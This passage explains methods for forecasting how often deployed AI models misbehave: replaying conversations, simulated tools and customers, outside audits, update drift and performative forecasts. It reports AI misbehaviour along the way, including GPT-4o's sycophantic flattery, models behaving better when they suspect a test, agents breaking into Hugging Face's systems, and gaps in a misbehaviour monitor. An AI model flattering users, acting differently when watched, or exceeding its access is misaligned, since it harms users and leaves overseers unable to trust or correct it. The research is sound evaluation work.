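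The causes of this variation are hard to separate. OpenAI changed the system's instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, and users may have changed what they asked. Some of the variation must also be chance. If the weekly rates for GPT-5.2 come from its sample of 200,000 conversations over about seven weeks, a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear in the sample only once or twice a week.

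This variation affects the baseline as well as the forecast, because "the same rate as last time" may mean the previous model's average or its rate in the final week. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, hoping to cover more kinds of use. They now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

### Whether models take a replay for a test

A replay can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three kinds of evidence.

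| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning says that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The separate copy recognised conventional tests mainly by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seemed to come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

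On this evidence, test awareness should distort a replay very little. In the earlier example, the shop's assistant made promises 1.9 percentage points less often when it suspected a test. If the rate of suspicion differs by 0.26 percentage points between replay and real use, the rate of promises shifts by about 0.005 points.

Two doubts remain. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, but in a real forecast an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that they differ from its own. The averages could also hide differences between kinds of conversation. If a model identifies conversations as possible tests mainly when they give it a chance to do something harmful, the small share it identifies this way could include many of the conversations that matter most.

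### Simulating tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and many of those uses change files or contact other computers. The developer often cannot restore everything to the state it was in when the original agent worked. The developer also cannot safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.5 did the work, and GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. To keep its responses realistic, GPT-5.4 could look at:

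- the record of the original task, including any errors and lost connections;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool requests and responses;
- online services, which it could read but not change.

Another model then saw the real and simulated versions of the same final stretch of work and had to identify the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real version in 11.6% of cases without the extra material and in 49.5% with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing.

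The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable judge might find differences that it missed. More importantly, a simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. In a more direct test of this, GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier tasks with simulated tools, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real internal use, just about within the margin of error. This is good evidence about the simulated environment, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model, which may act differently from the old one and request things from the tools that no record contains.

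### Finding misbehaviour that nobody expected

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated search of a simulated release would have found it in advance. They already knew of the problem when they ran the search, and the behaviour was fairly common. They describe the result as limited evidence that the search is sensitive.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and a search of real use found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion also depends on the search finding any behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

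OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests from before the model's release, gives some reason to doubt this assumption. OpenAI uses a monitor to rate the misbehaviour of its internal coding agents from 0 to 4, and staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate an unknown kind of misbehaviour, researchers removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3 or higher, so staff might never have seen many of them. OpenAI says it is developing further checks for unusual cases with low ratings.

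### What a good score can hide

The sample used by Williams and colleagues left out a large part of OpenAI's traffic. It included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software built on OpenAI's models, Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The main results therefore apply to ordinary chat, and people who choose a temporary chat for a sensitive subject may behave differently from those in the sample.

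The forecasts also predict what an automated grader will report, which may differ from what the model does. If the grader misses half of all harassment both before and after release, a forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high. False alarms matter most for rare behaviours. One false alarm per 100,000 replies would make up more than a quarter of GPT-5.4's reported rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe responses about self-harm. Graders usually need a model's written reasoning to identify deception, so a model that stopped writing down its intentions could appear less deceptive.

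Each simulated conversation ends after one new reply, so the user cannot react to it, and the earlier replies come from the old model. If the shop's new assistant tends to make vague offers and customers then press it to turn them into promises, replaying the old assistant's conversations will miss many of those promises. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

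New tools create a similar gap, since old conversations contain few requests for things the old system could not do. The method also cannot directly measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages and still uses adversarial tests for rarer dangers.

OpenAI built the model, chose the behaviours, ran the simulation, graded the results and wrote the report. It registered the forecasts publicly, which limits what it could have changed afterwards, but nobody outside the company can repeat the main test without its private conversations.

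### Published forecasts for later models

A forecasting method is more convincing if its users publish forecasts before each release and score them all. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, warning that the procedure was still experimental and sometimes had significant biases. The company also suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms in the fabricated-facts category.

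These forecasts have not received a fair test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the simulation changed so much after April that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the earlier estimates. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 might violate its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family, but reported no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the difference must therefore come from how OpenAI measured the behaviour. A developer that wants to score a forecast has to keep using the old measuring procedure, even after building a better one.

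The July forecasts predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5. Only two predicted changes were statistically significant: a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in poor responses about mental health, to 0.02%. The significance threshold was 10%, with no adjustment for the number of behaviours tested, so either change could be a false alarm.

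OpenAI also reports a median error of 1.2 for the improved simulation. That figure comes from using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, so it measures only the error due to the environment. It suggests that the repairs worked, but the actual forecasts could have a larger error.

The forecasts for GPT-5.5 also leave out the safeguards around the model. OpenAI expects real users to see lower rates than forecast, because these safeguards block some replies. A forecast for the deployed system would need an estimate of how many replies the safeguards block.

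### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats anonymously. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

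Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 10,000, but they are far too imprecise to detect a doubling of the rate.

The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works on long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll say the errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That is difficult to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for a group made up mostly of the same behaviours, unless they averaged the errors differently. It is easy to explain why the forecasts were worse, though, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages,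 and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning. When the grader saw only the model's replies and tool use, the average error for behaviours such as deception rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Anyone can use WildChat, so it allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 which answers contained misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure how good a model is in general.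 They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Without real conversations from the other companies, nobody can tell whether these rankings predict behaviour in real use.

### Simulated customers at a bank

A developer can also simulate the user, so that the user reacts to what the agent does. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues did this in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) for customer-service agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. Simulated customers talked to an agent that handled bank card delivery, and a model generated the responses of the bank's tools.

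The test of the simulation compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the agent that real customers had used. An automated grader applied five checks, such as whether the agent had looked up the delivery data. The score is the average share of checks that the agent failed.

| Version | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.437 |
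| 3 | 0.338 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 0.303 | 0.297 |

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst of the four versions, and correctly predicted whether each new version would do better or worse than the one before. A simpler simulation, which gave models a description of the task without planning the conversations in detail, ranked the best version last. The detailed simulation's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real scores, but with only four versions this is weak evidence. It put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six.

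The simulation's forecasts of the score itself were hardly better than assuming no change. Their average error over the three version changes was 0.050, compared with 0.056 when the previous version's real score was used as the forecast. Alcobaça and colleagues set up the simulation using other real conversations with the agent and made the comparison after all four versions had been in use, so a forecaster working before a release would have less information.

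The typical customer in Nubank's simulation wrote 111 words over six messages, while the typical real customer wrote 19 words over three. Replaying real conversations avoids this problem, but the user cannot respond to what the AI says. Simulated customers can respond, though not quite as real ones would. Which error matters more depends on the behaviour being checked. Checking for offensive replies requires realistic messages, while checking for mistakes in a long process requires a customer who answers questions.

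Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulation to choose which agents to try with real customers, and they do not claim that it reproduces real use. In one case, they screened 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations and selected an openly available model. In the simulation, this model failed to retrieve necessary information in 35.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. They revised the selected model's instructions to reduce these failures, then gave it to a random share of real customers. The proportion of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

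The trial shows that the chosen agent was better than the old one, but not how good the simulation was for choosing agents, because the rejected agents never reached customers. To find out, Nubank would also have to give a few of the rejected agents a small trial, which would expose some customers to worse service.

### Giving outsiders access

Simulated customers and public conversations cannot fully replace a developer's own records, but outside evaluators could work with those records on the developer's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Working on site makes it easier to protect private data, because the developer can control what leaves the building.

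Early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give evaluators employee-like access.

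Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether anything important was missing.

Their proposal focuses on companies' internal use of AI, so it would not automatically cover conversations with customers. Extending it to deployment simulation would require few new procedures. The evaluators could draw their own sample of conversations, keep pre-release copies of the forecasts and the grader, and score the forecasts themselves. They could also have people regrade some of the replies to show how far the reported rates depend on the grader. Even a few hundred replies would help if they included many that the grader had flagged, because a random sample of that size would probably contain no cases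 of the rarer behaviours.

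## Updates, changing users and forecasts that alter what they predict

How much of an old forecast remains usable depends on what has changed since: the model, the instructions and safeguards around it, the users and their tasks, or the contents of the system's memory.

### What survives each kind of change

A new model makes the old behaviour rates unreliable, but what the developer knows about users remains useful for a while. If 10% of the shop's customers were angry last week, about 10% will probably be angry on the day the new assistant launches. The developer can therefore use deployment simulation to measure the new model's rates on old conversations. The old rates no longer apply if the two models' responses to the same requests differ more than responses from repeated runs of the same model do.

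If the developer changes only a filter that checks replies before customers see them, the rate at which the model itself produces a behaviour should stay the same. Suppose the assistant writes 20 unwarranted promises per 100,000 conversations, and a new filter stops three-quarters of them. Customers should see about 5, unless they respond to a blocked reply by asking again. New instructions are more disruptive because they become part of the input to every reply and can affect behaviour they don't mention. A sudden change in the answers may be the only sign an outsider gets that the old rates no longer apply.

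When the users change, the mix of requests changes, but the rate of the behaviour for each kind of request may stay the same. The developer can then reweight the old rates by the new mix, as in the example where a delivery problem doubled the share of angry customers. Reweighting fails for new tasks, such as questions about import taxes, because the developer has no old rate to apply. A rising share of requests unlike any in the original sample is a sign that the forecast is no longer reliable, even if the overall behaviour rate hasn't changed yet.

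Memory can change how a system behaves without any release or edit, as the agents' notes did in the island experiment. A forecast based on new accounts stays valid for them but becomes less accurate for customers who have used the assistant for months. To test for this, a developer can copy some old accounts, clear the memory in the copies, and send the same requests to the originals and the copies. If the answers differ, a single rate can't describe both new and long-standing customers.

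The overall rate alone is not enough to identify which change has occurred. Williams and colleagues found that it can move a good deal while the same model stays in use. Regularly sending a fixed set of requests through an account with no memory helps to separate the causes. If the answers stay the same while the overall rate moves, the users or the memory are more likely causes than the model or its instructions.

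### ChatGPT's changing answers in 2023

In the best-known early study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. They told the models to think step by step and asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, so a customer who chose GPT-4 in March for its accuracy on this task would have had the less accurate model by June.

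Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to being told to think step by step. In March, the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, the instruction made almost no difference, and the average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. The June version called nearly every number composite (not prime), which gives about 50% accuracy on a test where half the numbers are composite.

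Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) replied to the study's first version, which tested whether models could identify primes but used only prime numbers. A model that always answers "composite" would score 0% on that test and 100% on one with only composite numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. They regularly repeat cheaper later training, which affects which of those capabilities the model displays.

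The results for the March version in the revised study and the reply still seem inconsistent, since a model that almost always guessed "prime" could not score 84% on a balanced test. The choice of composite numbers may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a prime factor below 30, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random, and about 95% of the composite numbers in their range have such a factor. A model could recognise multiples of 2 and 5 and still guess "prime" for the rest. The apparent size of the change therefore depended heavily on the mix of test questions.

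An update that changes a model's behaviour can break a company's product even if the model is still as capable as before. For example, the June version of GPT-4 added text around its computer code, so software that tried to run the whole answer failed. If the capability remains, new instructions may restore the old behaviour, and some of the old forecast may then apply again.

Comparing a model on two dates can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions every day or every month. According to Chen, Zaharia and Zou, it found mostly small shifts, under 5%, on common tests, so the large shifts they found may not be typical. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou says it is very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

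### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare developer's account of an update whose effects the company's own tests failed to predict. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that OpenAI calls sycophancy.

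Before release, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results from users. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to reveal it, because the trial relied on signs of approval such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them.

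OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training. If that explanation is right, a forecaster could have predicted the effect of each change correctly and still missed the effect of the whole update.

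By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from seeing the new version in use that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full reversal took about another day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting only a few days could reach many of them.

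OpenAI says that users had also changed, asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. The same tendency to agree does more harm in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a birthday poem, so a forecast based on the previous year's requests would have understated the danger. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened in general.

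Replaying past conversations with the new version would probably have produced many sycophantic replies, but someone would still have had to look for them. OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy in its release tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

### Forecasting an update before training it

A developer who could predict an update's effects before training the model would save time and reduce risk. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is possible for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The forecaster receives a description of the model, the examples and a kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, and must give the probability that training on those examples will make the misbehaviour meaningfully more common.

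The benchmark contains over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and asked each one 200 multiple-choice questions per misbehaviour, repeating each question 20 times. In one question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four answer options praises the idea.

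An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than

μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the changes that harmless datasets cause in the same model. The researchers set K for each model so that harmless datasets would rarely pass. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If K is 2, only an increase above 1.3 points counts.

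Their best forecaster uses four inputs. The first is an AI model's score for how consistently the dataset's examples teach the misbehaviour in question. The second is the highest such score for any misbehaviour, used as a measure of how broadly the dataset encourages bad conduct. The third is how often the misbehaviour in question increased in earlier training runs, and the fourth is how often the model showed it before training. A simple statistical formula (logistic regression) turns the four into a probability, relying mostly on the second.

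The test used 426 questions about the five most capable models and about datasets that were not used to fit the formula. Misbehaviour increased in 22% of these cases. The table gives AUROC and Brier scores. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where misbehaviour increased than to a random one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Lower Brier scores are better.

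| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with four inputs | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| An open model, Inkling, trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling without that training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| The same forecast of 22% every time | 0.500 | 0.173 |

The formula clearly beat the other forecasters, but its skill against a constant forecast of 22% was only about 0.23. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that the constant forecast had a better Brier score. Leading models that received only the basic description and a sample of the data did much worse, with AUROCs of at most 0.653. Models that forecast how training would affect them scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

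The 426 cases are less informative than they appear because they come from only 27 training runs, and six of the nine test datasets were versions of one public collection of conversations. The paper's margin of error is calculated as if every case were independent, so it is probably too narrow. Reassuringly, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 when the researchers divided the models and datasets in other ways.

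All the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on datasets of 1,000 examples. The GPT-4o update also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, so there may be no fixed set of answers for a forecaster to read in advance. The forecasts also cover whether a model will give certain multiple-choice answers more often, which a developer can't convert into a rate in real use. When the researchers used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from training data, the models trained on the rest usually gave fewer bad multiple-choice answers, but the benefit was unclear in longer simulated conversations.

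### Looking for the effect inside the model

Two related studies predict the effects of training from a model's internal activity. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examines preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the one marked as better. The paper uses a tool that splits the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusing a request. It predicts that training will strengthen a group of features if the group is more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

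They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on a widely used public dataset and compared its answers before and after training. Predictions about each group of features across the whole dataset closely matched the changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), perhaps because a single kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also showed that some of the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score worse on a safety test. The comparison used prompts from the training dataset, so it doesn't show how well the predictions would hold for users who make other kinds of requests.

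Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, study a harder case, in which the examples look harmless but still give the model a new preference. Before training the model on the examples, they run it on them and average its internal activity. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answers questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named the target.

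| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses nearly all of the change, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over a range of multiples, and a developer who had not yet trained the model might not know which multiple to choose. Even so, a keyword search and an AI model that read the examples both found nothing, so the internal activity seems to contain information that isn't apparent from the text. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of training, but outsiders can't use it on models whose internals are private.

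### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even if the model and its users would otherwise have stayed the same, people may act on a forecast and so change what happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Similarly, if customers read a forecast that the shop's assistant tends to give in when they insist, more of them could insist.

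The usual response to changing data is to retrain the forecasting model on the latest outcomes, but each new forecast changes the outcomes again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable forecast if

ε < γ ÷ β.

Here ε measures how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the forecasting model. γ is the smallest curvature of the error penalty around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the penalty's slope can change. For a forecast of a single number with a squared-error penalty, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

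Suppose the shop would see 30 unwarranted promises per 100,000 conversations if nobody did anything, and its staff check more replies when the forecast is higher. Each additional promise in the forecast then prevents ε promises. If the forecast is p, the outcome is

30 − εp,

and the next forecast repeats the latest outcome. The table starts from a forecast of 15.

| Round | Forecast, ε = 0.5 | Outcome | Forecast, ε = 1.2 | Outcome |
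|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 11.3 | 16.5 |

With ε at 0.5, the forecast's distance from the stable value of 20 halves each time. With ε at 1.2, staff overreact, and the swings grow until the forecast alternates between 0 and 30. Whether the same forecasting method works therefore depends on how people react to its forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

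The stable forecast doesn't always have the best score. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the probability of an event rises with the forecast. With suitable numbers, a forecast of 75% leads to a true probability of exactly 75% and an expected Brier score of 0.188. A forecast of 83% raises the true probability to only 77%, so it is overconfident. Yet its expected score is slightly better, at 0.183, because the event has become more certain. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where the stable forecast can be worse than the best one by any amount.

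A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore has a reason to influence events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers procedures that remove this incentive by repeatedly fitting the forecast to the outcomes that the last forecast produced. If these procedures converge, they reach an honest forecast, one that equals the probability it brings about. There may be several honest forecasts, and which one a procedure reaches can depend on the starting forecast.

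### Forecasting a fault and then fixing it

Suppose a developer forecasts 20 unwarranted promises per 100,000 conversations, adds a filter in response, and then observes only 5. The forecast was four times the observed rate, but it may have been correct for the system without the filter. It was also useful because it led the developer to add the filter.

The forecast should therefore state its condition: "If we release this version with the current safeguards, it will make 20 unwarranted promises per 100,000 conversations." Once the developer adds the filter, the condition is false and the forecast is not scored. The developer can then issue and score a second forecast, of 5 per 100,000, for the system with the filter.

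Keeping both figures also prevents a later mistake. After a few quiet months, a developer who looks only at recent outcomes might remove the filter to make replies faster, and the promises would return. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example of this mistake, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who always predicts that the last outcome will recur alternates between 1 and 0 and is wrong every time.

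Conditions also make it easier to excuse a bad forecast, because a developer can point to some small fix instead of admitting an error. The developer should therefore say before release which actions would cancel the forecast. Even then, the scored forecasts will be biased towards those that were too low, because forecasts that are too high are more likely to prompt a fix and so go unscored.

A developer can sometimes check what would have happened without the fix. If the fix is a filter, the developer can count the promises it blocks as well as those that get through. If the fix is a change to the instructions, the developer could keep the old instructions in a random 5% of conversations. At a million conversations a month, that would be 50,000 conversations, with about ten unwarranted promises if the original forecast was right. Ten cases allow only a rough check. A fix that prevents three-quarters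 of such promises would also have stopped seven or eight of them. For a seriously harmful behaviour, the developer would do better to replay past conversations with the unfixed version, so that no customer sees the result.

### Keeping forecasts up to date

A company that builds on someone else's model can sometimes pin the version, which means it keeps using one dated copy after newer ones appear. Pinning removes one of the largest sources of change, but users, memory and the websites the system reads can still change. A pinned model also misses later corrections. If a company could have pinned the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it would have kept that version after OpenAI reversed the update. Pinning is usually temporary. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, after which companies had to move to a newer one.

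Making a new forecast at every update avoids relying on old rates, but updates can be frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same product name. A full forecast each time uses computing power and may delay useful improvements. A developer could first test each update on a small fixed set of requests and make a full forecast only if the answers differ from the previous version's. That would use less computing power, but it could easily miss a rare fault or one, like sycophancy, that nobody had thought to measure.

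A forecast needs expiry conditions, which the developer should write down when it makes the forecast. For the shop's assistant, the forecast might expire after three months, or earlier if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools or safeguards. It might also expire if more than 15% of customers are angry or more than 5% of requests fit none of the known types. These limits are partly arbitrary. The developer will replace good forecasts too often if the limits are too strict, and keep using bad ones if they are too loose.

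The developer can also score the forecast continuously and withdraw it when the outcomes no longer fit. Suppose it tracks 20 behaviours and compares each week's counts with the forecast. If it raises an alarm whenever a count is so high that it would occur less than 5% of the time under a correct forecast, it can expect up to one false alarm a week. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% reduces this to about one a year, but makes real changes harder to detect.

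The stricter limit makes a real increase harder to detect, especially when the behaviour is rare. If the forecast is 20 cases a week and cases are independent, the alarm requires at least 36 cases. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would sound in about three weeks out of four. If the forecast is 2 cases a week, the alarm requires at least 9 cases, and after a doubling it would sound in only about 2% of weeks. The developer could add up the counts over several months, but customers would encounter the fault in the meantime. For behaviours this rare, giving the forecast a fixed expiry date and then running new tests is safer than waiting for a problem to appear in the counts.
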